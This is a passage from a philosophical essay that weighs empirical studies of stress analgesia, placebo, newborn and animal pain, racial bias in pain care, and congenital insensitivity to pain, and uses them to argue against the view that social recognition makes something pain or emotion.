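Even if a soldier felt less pain because of what his wound meant to him, something in his body had to dull the pain. One candidate is endorphins, opioids that the brain produces. Researchers can test whether endorphins are involved by giving people naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids.

In *Naloxone-reversible analgesic response to combat-related stimuli in posttraumatic stress disorder* (1990), Roger Pitman and colleagues showed a 15-minute video of dramatised combat to eight Vietnam veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder and eight without it. After the video, the veterans with the disorder rated standard heat stimuli as 30% less painful if they had received a placebo, but their ratings did not fall if they had received naloxone. The other veterans' ratings did not fall with either. The veterans did not know which they had received, so a wish to seem tough should have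 lowered their ratings equally in both cases. With only eight people in each group, the result needed support from other studies.

Some of that support comes from a systematic review, *Endogenous Opioid Antagonism in Physiological Experimental Pain Models*, which includes seven studies of pain relief caused by stress. Naloxone reversed the relief in all seven, although in one it did so for only one of two kinds of pain. In four, it also reversed changes in spinal reflexes. Reflexes are a measure of nociception rather than pain, but people cannot easily adjust them to please an experimenter, and weaker nociception would normally mean less pain.

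Endorphins are only part of the explanation. Bruehl, Morris and al'Absi (2022), in *Stress-induced analgesia*, analysed data from 72 young adults who gave a speech and did mental arithmetic before receiving pulses of heat. Stress lowered their first pain rating by about three points on a 100-point scale, and a drug that blocks opioids did not prevent this. The drop was also far smaller than in many of Beecher's soldiers, who reported no pain at all.

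Stress dulls pain in other animals as well. In one experiment that Gannon describes, rats that had received electric shocks for ten minutes tolerated more pain afterwards than rats that had not. A soldier who sees his wound as a way out of the war relies on what he knows about armies and hospitals. That knowledge may trigger the mechanism that dulls his pain, but the mechanism also works in animals that lack such knowledge.

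### Neck pain in Lithuania and back pain in Germany

In many Western countries, some people have neck pain and headaches for months or years after a rear-end car crash, a condition known as late whiplash. Harald Schrader and colleagues studied it in Lithuania in 1996, when few drivers there had insurance for such injuries and few people expected them to last. Using police records, they found 202 people who had been in a rear-end crash one to three years earlier and compared them with people of the same age and sex from the general population. Neck pain was about as common in the crash group (35%) as in the comparison group (33%), and the team found nobody with persistent or disabling symptoms from the crash.

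Critics pointed out that the sample consisted of people who had been in crashes, whether or not they were hurt. Only 31 of the 202 remembered having neck pain soon afterwards. If one in ten people with such early pain normally develops lasting pain, the team could have expected about three cases, and might have found none by chance.

In 1999, Diana Obelieniene, Schrader and others published a second Lithuanian study, which partly answered this criticism by following 210 people from soon after their crashes. Nearly half had neck pain or headache at first. Nobody's initial neck pain lasted longer than 17 days, and after a year the group had no more symptoms than a comparison group. This makes it more likely that something about the setting protects Lithuanians. They might be protected by expecting to recover, or by having no insurance claim to keep the injury on their minds.

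Heiner Raspe and colleagues suggested in 2008 that back pain might be a "communicable disease". Back pain was less common in the East than in the West just after German reunification, but the difference disappeared over the following decade or so. Raspe's team proposed that East Germans had picked up harmful Western beliefs about backs from the media and from people they met. But reunification also brought unemployment and a new health system to the East, and the surveys could not rule these out as causes. The surveys also could not show whether East Germans felt more pain or had become more likely to report it, since someone who learns that a stiff back is a medical problem may start to mention an ache that was always there.

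### Other people's ratings and reactions

In a 2016 experiment by Leonie Koban and Tor Wager, participants saw, before each burst of heat, pain ratings that supposedly came from other people. When those ratings were high, participants rated the same heat as more painful and sweated more, as measured by skin conductance. People who were only conforming in what they said would have had no reason to sweat more. However, people who expect severe pain may sweat from apprehension, so skin conductance does not by itself show that the heat hurt more.

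Colloca and Benedetti showed in 2009 that people can learn pain relief by watching someone else. Their participants watched a person who seemed to feel less pain whenever a light of one colour came on. When the participants then received equally strong shocks themselves, they rated the ones that came with that light as less painful. The effect was about as large as in people who had learned the association from their own experience. In 2023 Meeuwis and colleagues pooled studies of this kind and found a small to medium effect on reported pain.

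Doctors can have a similar effect on their patients. Benedetti describes experiments in which injecting salt water in full view of the patient relieved as much pain as a hidden dose of 6 to 8 milligrams of morphine. In 1978 Jon Levine and colleagues found that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, could prevent this sort of relief. Later research confirmed the finding but also showed that some placebo relief does not involve opioids. An injection reassures people only if they know something about medicine, so in these cases a social practice probably reduces how much a person hurts.

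### Patients whom nobody believes

The philosopher Axel Honneth holds that people need three kinds of recognition to have a good relationship with themselves. Love and friendship give them self-confidence, legal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for what they contribute to society gives them self-esteem. *Chronic pain patients' need for recognition and their current struggle* (Koesling and Bozzaro, 2021) applies this theory to patients' published statements. Friends and relatives drift away from people with chronic pain, officials contest their entitlements, and those who cannot work feel that the world has no use for them. One patient explained that people like her often carry a walking stick so that others will understand that something is wrong.

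Mellier, Balis and colleagues (2024), in *Recognition at the Heart of the Complex Situations Experienced by People*, interviewed 24 French-speaking people in Belgium who had chronic muscle or joint pain and complicated medical or social circumstances. The researchers turned to Honneth's theory after the invisibility of the pain and the lack of a diagnosis emerged as the central theme. One man, Guillaume, said he had at one time not known whether he was inventing his pain. Sarah found that insurance representatives became nicer once her rheumatologist used names such as "ankylosing spondylitis". Hamina described a medical examiner who lifted her leg weeks after back surgery and showed no concern when she cried and told him to stop. He then cut her disability score from 10 points to 7.

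Disbelief also affected what patients said about their pain. Nathalie stopped mentioning hers because people told her to stop complaining. Another patient's daughter decided that her mother should complain more in hospital because she thought the staff would not listen otherwise. How much patients complain may therefore depend on who is listening as well as on how much they hurt.

Neither study measured pain, so neither can show whether disbelief made it worse. In IASP's *Pain as a threat to the social self*, the psychologist Kai Karos argues that disbelief can worsen pain, because pain gets worse when it threatens people's needs for control, relationships and fairness. Koesling and Bozzaro also cite research that links social support to lower levels of chronic pain. It is plausible that support reduces pain, but the link may instead exist because people in less pain find it easier to keep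 their friends.

The constitutive claim in Honneth's theory is about a person's relationship with themselves, not about pain. Patients whom others disbelieve lose acknowledgement, and sometimes a legal status such as entitlement to disability benefits, but being disbelieved does not remove their pain. Sarah's brother told her that she would stop hurting if she went back to work. A year later he broke his foot, developed severe pain and apologised. His apology made sense because she had been in pain all along.

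### Taking the practice away

The McGill experiment shows that social settings can change how much pain people will accept, and the naloxone experiments are good evidence that circumstances can change how much a stimulus hurts. The cases of Beecher's soldiers and the emergency patients suggest that circumstances sometimes determine whether an injury hurts at all. But this doesn't show that those circumstances are part of what pain is. A local anaesthetic can also determine whether an injury hurts, and nobody concludes from this that the absence of anaesthetic is part of what pain is.

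The removal test requires taking away the practice while leaving the organism unchanged, and none of these studies did that. The soldier who expects to go home and the participant who has just seen a row of high ratings are both in a different bodily state from people without those expectations. If the setting affects pain by changing the nervous system, it is one of the pain's causes, just as the hot pan is.

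The Lithuanian studies come closest to testing what happens without the social practice, because most people there lacked the insurance and the expectations that accompany late whiplash elsewhere. Crashes also seem not to have been linked to lasting pain there, though a third of the comparison group had neck pain. "Late whiplash" may therefore be partly a social category, even though a stiff neck hurts whatever people call it. A stiff neck becomes a case of late whiplash only where people trace it to a crash, and they have more reason to do so where an insurer might pay.

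### Pain without a lesion

A constructionist can reply that these arguments are easier to make when the pain has an obvious cause, such as a burn or a wound. But many people with chronic pain have no injury or disease that doctors can find. If nothing in their tissues makes it true that they are in pain, perhaps it is true only because there is a social practice of counting what they report as pain.

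*Inaudible and invisible* (Bornemann-Cimenti, 2026) calls diagnosis a "technology of recognition" because it gives patients standing as genuinely ill people, time off work and access to support. The article also draws on Ian Hacking's idea that classifying people changes how they behave and understand themselves, so a diagnostic label may strengthen the experience it names.

A patient without a detectable lesion may still have something unusual in their nervous system. Doctors who call such pain "nociplastic" attribute it to altered nociception, which is a claim about the patient's body, though no test can conclusively confirm it. Even if the patient's nervous system were entirely normal, they would still feel pain, and if Kripke is right, feeling pain is all that being in pain requires. Bornemann-Cimenti similarly holds that pain is a real experience whatever is happening in the tissue,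 and that the absence of a lesion is no reason to doubt the suffering.

Recognition is also a poor substitute for the missing lesion in explaining pain, because the same patients often lack both. After three ultrasounds and a full scan, Guillaume was told that nothing was wrong and that he would have to learn to live with "phantom pain". If pain required either a lesion or other people's recognition, he might not have been in pain.

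The constructionist could fall back on saying that Guillaume recognised the pain himself, using a concept he had learned from others. Studies of soldiers, drivers and patients cannot refute this, because they all learned the concept of pain as children. The rats that were given shocks never learned it, yet their sensitivity to pain fell much as a stressed person's does. A constructionist would have to say that only the rats' nociception fell.

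## Pain and fear that nobody recognises

A constructionist who says that only the rats' nociception fell denies that the rats were in pain. Doctors once said much the same about newborn babies, and slave owners said it about the people they punished. Those denials now look like terrible mistakes, but it is hard to see how they were mistakes if recognition is what makes a state pain.

### The argument from mistaken denial

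Suppose recognition confers pain in the way that acceptance makes paper into money. The argument against this view goes as follows.

1. Someone is in pain only if their community treats them as being in pain. (This is the view under test.)
2. A community sincerely denies that newborns feel pain, and treats them accordingly.
3. By step 1, those newborns are not in pain.
4. The denial is therefore true, and nothing the community learns later could show that it was false.
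5. But a community can be wrong about whether newborns are in pain, and can find out that it was.

Steps 4 and 5 conflict. Anyone who accepts step 5 and agrees that a community could behave as step 2 describes has to give up step 1.

Whether something is money depends on whether people accept it as money. If people in a town refuse cowrie shells as payment, the shells are not money there. If they later accept them, the shells become money from that day, not retroactively. If pain worked this way, surgeons who came to believe that newborns feel pain would have created the pain they were trying to treat, and their earlier disbelief would have prevented it.

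To support step 5, a critic needs evidence about the babies themselves that does not depend on what anyone thought of them. The fact that doctors now recognise newborns' pain is not enough, because it is consistent with the conferral view, which implies that the pain began when the recognition did.

### Operations on newborns

Doctors had several reasons for doubting that newborns felt pain. Anand and Hickey wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987 that early neurological studies had concluded that newborns react to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Other doctors had argued that babies who would not remember a pain could not interpret it as adults do, or that a high pain threshold would protect babies during birth. In her lecture *What Is Pain?*, Joanna Bourke quotes a 1938 surgical textbook's claim that even major operations on young infants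 required no anaesthetic, and that a sponge dipped in sugar water would often calm the baby.

But some doctors withheld pain relief without denying pain. *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (Anand, Sippell and colleagues, 1988) attributed the widespread use of light anaesthesia to worry about the side effects of stronger drugs. Records from Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, fit this explanation. According to *The use of opioids in neonates* (1987), 14% of the 933 newborns in its surgical intensive care unit between 1980 and 1984 received opioids after surgery. The figure was 37% for babies on ventilators but only 7% for babies breathing by themselves, as one would expect if doctors feared that opioids would stop a baby's breathing. A doctor with that fear may well believe that the baby hurts, so the textbook is better evidence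 of denial than the practice is.

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues tested the effect of stronger anaesthesia on sixteen babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth. All received nitrous oxide, which is a weak anaesthetic, and a form of curare, which paralyses the muscles. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

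The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger rises in adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other stress hormones, and in blood sugar and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine also contained more of a substance that muscles release as they break down. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications. The babies' bodies responded even though curare had kept all sixteen from crying or flinching, which left the people in the operating theatre with little to recognise.

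A stress response is not the same as pain, because the body can release stress hormones in someone who is unconscious. Researchers have since looked for more direct evidence of pain in the brain. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) scanned ten adults and ten babies less than a week old while pricking their feet. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults also became active in the babies. These included the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain is. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which in adults help give a pain emotional significance and anticipate what will happen next.

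The babies also seemed more sensitive. A force of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of the brain in babies and less than 1% in adults. Goksan and colleagues call any inference about experience highly speculative, but argue that the more a baby's brain activity resembles an adult's, the more likely their experiences are to be similar.

Later studies have complicated this comparison. *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis* compared newborns' responses with patterns derived from adult scans. The newborns' brain activity matched the adult patterns for "pain" and "nociceptive", but not those for "unpleasant", "salience" or "arousal". In *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025) examined scans of 372 infants aged 26 to 42 weeks, counted from the mother's last period. Connections between regions that register the location and strength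 of pain reached adult levels at 34 to 36 weeks. Connections between regions involved in its unpleasantness reached them at 36 to 38 weeks, but connections between regions involved in appraising pain were still immature at full term.

Jones and colleagues conclude that preterm babies can register a harmful stimulus but are less able to find it aversive, and cannot consciously appraise it. Lorenzo Fabrizi, a member of the team, suggests in Cosmos' *Babies experience pain before they can comprehend it* that newborns' experience of pain may be "totally different" from that of adults. But the infants were asleep and received no painful stimulus, so the team inferred what babies can feel from the connections in their brains.

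This is a problem for anyone who treats the fentanyl trial as the discovery that newborns feel pain, because the babies in that trial were preterm. The evidence of pain is stronger for babies born at full term. But the remaining doubt does not support the view that recognition confers pain. All 372 infants were at most two weeks old, and none had learned a concept of pain. If a baby at 41 weeks can suffer and a baby at 28 weeks can't, the difference is in their brains, and doctors could wrongly attribute pain or wrongly deny it.

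### Patients whose pain others underrate

Adults can say that they hurt, so anyone who denies their pain has to contradict them. Even so, the nineteenth-century American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that black people had a disease that made them unable to feel pain when they were punished. Other doctors of the time thought that black patients could undergo surgery with little or no pain. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) describes this history and tests whether related beliefs persist.

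In one study, 222 white American medical students and residents read two invented cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone, in which one patient was black and the other white. They rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. They then judged 15 statements about biological differences between black and white people, 11 of which were false. About half the participants thought that at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted the false statement that black people have thicker skin.

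Participants who accepted more of the false statements rated the black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's. They were also about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an appropriate painkiller for the black patient. Participants who accepted fewer false statements rated the black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their recommendations did not differ significantly by the patient's race. The false beliefs mostly went with higher ratings for the white patient rather than lower ratings for the black one, which Hoffman and colleagues had not expected. The students may therefore have been giving white patients extra sympathy.

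The experiment is evidence of bias, but its cases were invented, so only studies of actual patients can show that someone missed real pain. In a study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, physicians rated pain lower than the patients themselves did for 47% of black patients and 33.5% of other patients. In another, 57% of black patients with broken limbs received painkillers in an emergency department, compared with 74% of white patients, though both groups reported similar pain.

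The bias seems to depend partly on social rank. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that both white and black Americans, including nurses, assumed that black people feel less pain. Their later experiments traced this assumption to beliefs about status and the hardship that goes with it, rather than to race as such. If recognition constituted pain, people assumed to be hardened should feel less of it. But Hoffman and colleagues note that black patients tend to report *more* pain than white patients, which is easy to explain if the assumption is wrong.

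Unequal treatment has continued, though it does not always involve disbelief. *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany* describes a Johns Hopkins study, presented in 2024, which found that black patients were 74% more likely than white patients to be prescribed opioids alone after surgery. Combinations of painkillers generally control pain better. A doctor might detect a patient's pain and still treat it badly, which would be a failure to acknowledge the patient's claim to good care.

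### Octopuses and crabs

A severed octopus arm still pulls away from a pinch, so withdrawal is not evidence of pain. To find out whether an animal feels pain, researchers therefore look for behaviour that a reflex cannot explain.

Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, tested octopuses in a tank with two chambers whose walls had different patterns. Crook found out which chamber each octopus preferred, injected dilute acetic acid into one of its arms, and confined it to that chamber. These octopuses later avoided the chamber, while octopuses that had received salt water kept their original preference. Crook gave other octopuses the same acid injection, then the local anaesthetic lidocaine, and put them in the chamber they had liked less, which they came to prefer. Lidocaine did not have this effect on octopuses that had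 not received acid, so the drug does not seem to be pleasant in itself.

Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, point out that no group in the experiment received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine, so the octopuses may have chosen the second chamber only because it was not the one where the acid had hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review from October 2026, still treats the missing group as an important limitation. It affects the evidence that octopuses value relief, but not the evidence that they learn to avoid a place where they were injected with acid.

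Schnell and colleagues use eight criteria for sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant feelings. These include having nerve cells that detect harm, weighing a threat against a reward, and tending a wound. They judge that octopuses satisfy seven of the eight, with high or very high confidence in six. The evidence for squid and cuttlefish is weaker, mainly because few people have studied them.

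Some scientists still doubt that octopuses feel pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* argues that removing one part of an octopus's brain leaves intact its escape swimming and some of its learning from electric shocks. It also argues that pain is unlikely to produce all these responses, because it would have to arise separately in several regions. The evidence on crabs is also mixed. Barr and Elwood (2024) found in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* that crabs rubbed a leg injected with acid, and that some cast the leg off. Morphine did not reduce these responses.

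It is therefore likely, but not certain, that octopuses feel pain. Repeating Crook's experiment with another group of octopuses would make this more certain, but people becoming more willing to count them as sufferers would not. People have given octopuses a legal status, but that status is different from pain. British law on animal experiments has covered the common octopus since 1993, but it did not extend to other cephalopods, such as squid, until after 2010. Many countries give cephalopods no protection at all. It would be absurd to infer that the common octopus began to feel pain in Britain well before squid did, and that neither has begun to in countries that don't protect them.

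### Fear, or only a defensive circuit

A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone will freeze when it hears the tone. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, writes that everyone can recognise fear in many animal species, but scientists disagree about what fear is. Some think the word cannot properly apply to animals, because nobody can know whether an animal feels afraid.

Joseph LeDoux, who studied how rats respond to threats, has come to a similar view. He now attributes their freezing to "survival circuits" that detect danger and prepare the body for it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Redefining Fear*, he calls fear "a cognitive event" that depends on memories, expectations and concepts, and compares it to soup. Carrots and water become soup ingredients only when a cook makes soup from them. Similarly, a pounding heart and an aroused brain become components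 of fear only when a brain combines them with an understanding of the situation.

Unlike LeDoux, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2018) argues that "fear" and "anger" should refer to states that motivate behaviour, whether or not the creature feels anything. He thinks the two theories have a good deal in common. On his usage, the freezing rat is afraid if it is in the right motivational state, whereas LeDoux's usage also requires a certain kind of conscious experience, which freezing cannot establish.

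Barrett's position is close to LeDoux's, but she also holds that an emotion's functions depend on a concept that a group shares. LeDoux requires memory, expectations and concepts, which an animal with a suitable brain might acquire alone. So if LeDoux is right that rats lack fear, that may be because their brains can't construct it, not because they live outside a social practice. Pober's objection that dogs obviously feel fear is a problem for both accounts, but evidence for LeDoux's account is not necessarily evidence for Barrett's.

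### Could recognition be potential?

A constructionist can reply that pain requires only that others *could* recognise it. On this view, the newborns of 1938 were in pain, because better-informed doctors would have recognised it, and the textbook was wrong.

But what people can recognise depends on their methods. A baby paralysed with curare shows few visible signs of pain, and no one in 1938 could scan its brain. If "could" means using the methods of the time, some of these pains began to exist only when scanners were invented. If it means using any possible method, the reply is no longer a claim that recognition constitutes pain. The same is true of the weaker reading of "mutually recognizable" in the definition that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2018.

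A constructionist might instead define pain as whatever informed and unprejudiced people would recognise as pain. This keeps other people in the definition and implies that Cartwright was wrong, but it faces the same difficulty as Psarros's right of appeal. If informed doctors would agree because the baby hurt, they are only detecting the pain. If they would agree for some other reason, it is hard to say what makes them informed.

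### Could a wider community do the recognising?

A second reply is that not everyone in the community denied the pain. Enslaved people surely recognised one another's pain, despite what Cartwright wrote. Nurses also disagreed with the textbooks about newborns. National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants* reports that in the early 1980s, nurses in an intensive care unit asked the researcher Celeste Johnston for a way to measure infants' pain. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits Jill Lawson with helping to change practice after her premature son had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died.

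This reply keeps the constitutive claim, but it has implausible consequences. If one person's recognition is enough, then of two babies in neighbouring cots, one could have been in pain and the other not, just because the second had a sceptical nurse. If recognition by most people is required, the slave owners could have been right wherever they were the majority. The constructionist could say that only the right people's recognition counts, but the obvious reason for trusting the nurses over the textbook is that they were better at telling when a baby was in pain.

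Perhaps later generations count as part of the community. Some statuses apply retroactively, as when a court annuls a marriage and the law treats the couple as never having been married. If so, doctors in the 1980s made it true that babies in 1938 had been in pain, and doctors in 2080 would make it false again if they went back to the old view.

A better version of the reply relies on a community's rules instead of its verdicts. A company can owe a tax that nobody has noticed, because the tax code applies to it. Similarly, a community might have a rule that anyone in a certain condition is in pain, but fail to see that the rule covers newborns or black patients. In the terms that Nomura and colleagues borrow from Epstein, the community anchors the category, while the baby's own condition grounds the particular case. On this version, social practice can still constitute pain even though people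 can mistakenly deny it, and no one person's opinion decides whether someone is in pain.

The difficulty returns if a community's rule for pain exempts everyone under a year old. Just as companies exempted from a tax owe nothing, babies in that community would, on this account, not be in pain, however badly a surgeon hurt them. A constructionist could reply that such a rule would not be about *pain*. That seems right, but then the category has to fit something about babies that the community did not decide. The rules would determine what the word "pain" means, as Wittgenstein's argument suggested, but they would not determine which creatures are in pain.

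### Could there be hurt without pain?

The constructionist's third reply is that the newborn has affect but not pain. The baby feels something unpleasant when a needle goes into its heel, but the feeling becomes pain only once the child has learned to experience it as pain. This seems to fit the findings of Jones and colleagues, who doubt that newborns can appraise a harmful stimulus.

This preserves a constitutive claim, because a learned concept would still be necessary for pain. But it concedes that babies can hurt, which is what most people wanted to know. Parents whose baby is about to have surgery would not be comforted to hear that it will hurt terribly without being pain. If the unpleasant feeling resembles the kind that goes with injury, the 2020 definition already counts it as pain, and so does ordinary English. The constructionist's claim then applies only to a narrower state,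 something like pain that a person understands as pain, and nobody doubts that understanding requires learning.

The reply would be more substantial if learning the concept made a neutral signal unpleasant, or a mildly unpleasant one severe. These are testable claims about what causes suffering. The second could easily be true in some cases, but the first is hard to reconcile with octopuses that avoid the place where they were injected with acid, or with babies who cry long before they can understand the word "hurt".

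### Emotion is a harder case

The argument from mistaken denial also works against the view that other people confer emotions. Even if everyone in the office insists that the insulted clerk is merely tired, the clerk is still angry, and they are wrong.

This example does not refute Barrett's account, because on that account the clerk's anger depends on the clerk's own brain. However, Barrett cannot easily say that the colleagues are *wrong*. Averill can say that they have misapplied the rules for anger, as officials might overlook a tax. The example therefore refutes only the claim that anger exists when and because others acknowledge it, and neither Barrett nor Averill makes so simple a claim.

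Newborns and animals are less of a problem for a social account of emotion than for a social account of pain. Suppose a doctor says that a newborn startled by a loud bang feels a nasty agitation but not fear. A brain scan might show that the agitation is stronger than the doctor thought, but it could not show that the doctor was wrong about fear unless we had already decided that this kind of agitation is enough for fear. By contrast, once everyone agrees that the baby hurts, there is no further question about whether it is in pain.

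A third reply, about affect, is therefore much more plausible for emotion. People ordinarily expect fear to be *of* something and anger to involve a grievance. A creature could feel awful without having an object of fear or a grievance, and a scientist could deny that it was angry without denying that it was suffering. For some emotions the denial is plainly correct. An octopus cannot have accidie, the medieval monk's disgust at his religious duties, however bad it feels.

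Fear of an immediate danger is the hardest case for Barrett. The rat has learned that the tone means a shock is coming and prepares for it, so its response is about something. Adolphs reports that rodent studies have found highly specific brain circuits for fear. Barrett usually answers that these circuits are for freezing or fleeing, not for fear. But if the rat feels bad because it expects to be hurt, it has much of what people mean by "fear" without having needed a community to acquire it.

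## People who share the practice but lack the usual bodily states

Some people learned the words for pain and anger as children and know the rules for using them, but their bodies do not produce the usual signals. They are the opposite of the rat that freezes at a tone but belongs to no community that talks about fear. If social practice were enough for pain or anger, these people should have them anyway.

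### Children who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel it. In one form, mutations in a single gene leave nerve cells without Nav1.7, a sodium channel they need to signal injury. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the damage. At four, she broke a bone in her foot. Since she did not react as if it hurt, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed the foot. By five, she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had reasoned with her, and the sight of blood upset her.

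Children like her can learn much of the practice. Six members of three families from northern Pakistan had never felt pain, but the older ones knew what ought to hurt and acted as if in pain after football tackles. Unlike Wittgenstein's dog, these players have the surroundings needed to pretend to be in pain. If the referee stops play and a teammate helps one of them up, he has everything that other people can confer on someone in pain, but he still feels no pain.

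The player cannot sincerely say "my leg hurts", because his leg does not hurt. A defender of the social view might answer that the player therefore takes part in the practice only as an outsider. But if sincerity requires the feeling, it requires something that the rest of the practice did not provide.

### Judging pain in others

These people might instead have failed to grasp the concept. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a book extract, introduces Paul, who has never felt pain and finds other people's pain hard to understand. Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well people with Paul's condition understand pain in others. When the researchers described imaginary situations, people with the condition rated the pain much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of painful events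 in which nobody winced or cried out, they gave lower and more varied ratings than the other group and were less disturbed.

Among people with the condition, the more empathetic gave higher pain ratings, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. The Psychologist describes a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Danziger's team found a similar pattern. The more empathetic patients had more activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. The patients may work out by reasoning what other people partly imagine from their own experience.

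People who have never felt pain have mastered the practice well but not completely. The gap is too small to explain why they feel no pain. Hoffman and colleagues found that many of the medical students they tested also misjudged other people's pain, and nobody would expect those students to be unable to feel pain. It is far more likely that never having felt pain makes it harder to judge by sight how painful an injury is.

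### Changing the body and leaving the practice alone

Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, did something like the reverse of the removal test. They found that mice without the sodium channel Nav1.7 produce extra opioids in their sensory nerve cells, and that the opioid blocker naloxone restored most of the animals' sensitivity. They then gave naloxone to one person born without the channel. This person never noticed brief bursts of painful heat without the drug, but with it they detected 80% of the bursts and mentioned pain in a leg they had broken several times.

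The infusion changed the person's physiology, but they knew the same words and had the same friends before and after it. The remark about the leg matters more than the detection of heat, because a person can detect heat without hurting, but it is one remark by one person who may have expected the drug to do something. The results in mice make it less likely that expectation explains the whole effect. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* reports later experiments in which naloxone reversed 71% of the insensitivity in mice without the channel, while a form of the drug that cannot reach the central nervous system had no effect.

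Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe another case, this one involving an injury instead of a drug. Doctors had recognised a 37-year-old woman's insensitivity to pain when she was seven. She broke her pelvis, apparently during a painless labour, and nobody discovered the fractures for two months. Bleeding had also put pressure on a nerve root. Four months after the birth, she complained of constant buzzing and electric shocks in her legs, and of a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She began to say that her hip "hurt", and she went to a pain clinic.

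Wheeler and colleagues conclude that these sensations were pain as other people know it, partly because they were unpleasant enough for her to seek treatment. If they are right, she had known the word "pain" for decades before nerve damage gave her anything to apply it to. Someone who thinks that pain requires a learned concept can accept this, since she already had the concept when the buzzing started. The case even supports a social account of how people learn the word. She must have picked it up largely from other people, although according to the 1979 IASP note everyone learns it through early experiences of injury.

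Psarros avoids the objection because he makes a working system of nociceptors and nerves necessary for perceiving pain. This fits his claim that no complete list of properties can define pain, since one necessary condition is not a complete list. But the condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his account. A community's norms entitle anyone with a broken leg to complain, so Psarros has to appeal to what the football player feels to explain why "my leg hurts" would still be the wrong thing for him to say. The naloxone experiment also counts against Psarros's denial that a normally working nervous system causes people to perceive pain, because the drug strengthened the signals entering the mice's spinal cords and the human participant began to notice the heat.

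### Pain that does not bother the patient

Doctors once described many people with congenital insensitivity to pain as *indifferent* to it, as if they felt it and did not mind. Nagasako (2003) explains that those with abnormal sensory nerves now count as insensitive. Real indifference does seem to occur after some kinds of brain damage. People with *pain asymbolia* feel a stimulus and can identify it as painful, but it causes them little or no distress.

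Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first patient in 1928. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, the patient could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but did not find painful stimuli unpleasant, and doctors have reported only about 30 cases since. The patient also had sensory aphasia, which impairs the understanding of language, and so is a poor example of someone who fully shares the practice. Six stroke patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988 are better examples. They could recognise that a stimulus was painful but hardly reacted to it.

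Whether these patients are in pain depends on the definition. The IASP's definition requires an unpleasant experience, so a sensation that does not bother the patient is not pain. McCaffery's nursing rule counts it as pain if the patient says it is. On either definition, the patients had a sensation, applied a learned concept to it correctly, and had doctors who agreed with them, but the sensation did not distress them. This is a problem for the view that categorising a neutral sensation as pain is enough to make it unpleasant.

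The evidence on asymbolia is thin. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that Berthier's team tested the six patients soon after their strokes, and that the damage often extended well beyond the insula, the region usually linked to asymbolia. By 2015 nobody had replicated the finding. The paper's own patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions that researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain, but still found pain distressing. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, still lists asymbolia as an occasional result of insula damage. The condition probably exists, but it is unclear which damage causes it.

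### Anger without the heat

An injury to the spinal cord cuts off many of the signals between the brain and the body below the injury. If emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, as William James and more recently Prinz argued, such an injury should weaken them, and a higher injury should weaken them more.

Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 male veterans with spinal cord injuries, about five for each of five regions of the spine. The injuries were 2 to 17 years old. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from afterwards. The table shows how many men reported each kind of change.

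| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Four of the five men with injuries in the neck said their fear had greatly decreased. One had dropped a cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it, and was surprised at how calm he felt. None of the five men with injuries at the base of the spine reported less fear, and three reported more, mostly about falling.

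Another man with a neck injury said that he still yelled and swore at injustice, because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but that it was "a mental kind of anger". He fits Averill's role almost perfectly, since he has seen a wrong, objects to it, and expects the objection to have an effect. Hohmann calls this acting, which seems too strong, because the man did think that something was unjust. We would naturally say that he was angry in one way but not in another, whereas nobody would say that a person who felt no pain still had a toothache in some way.

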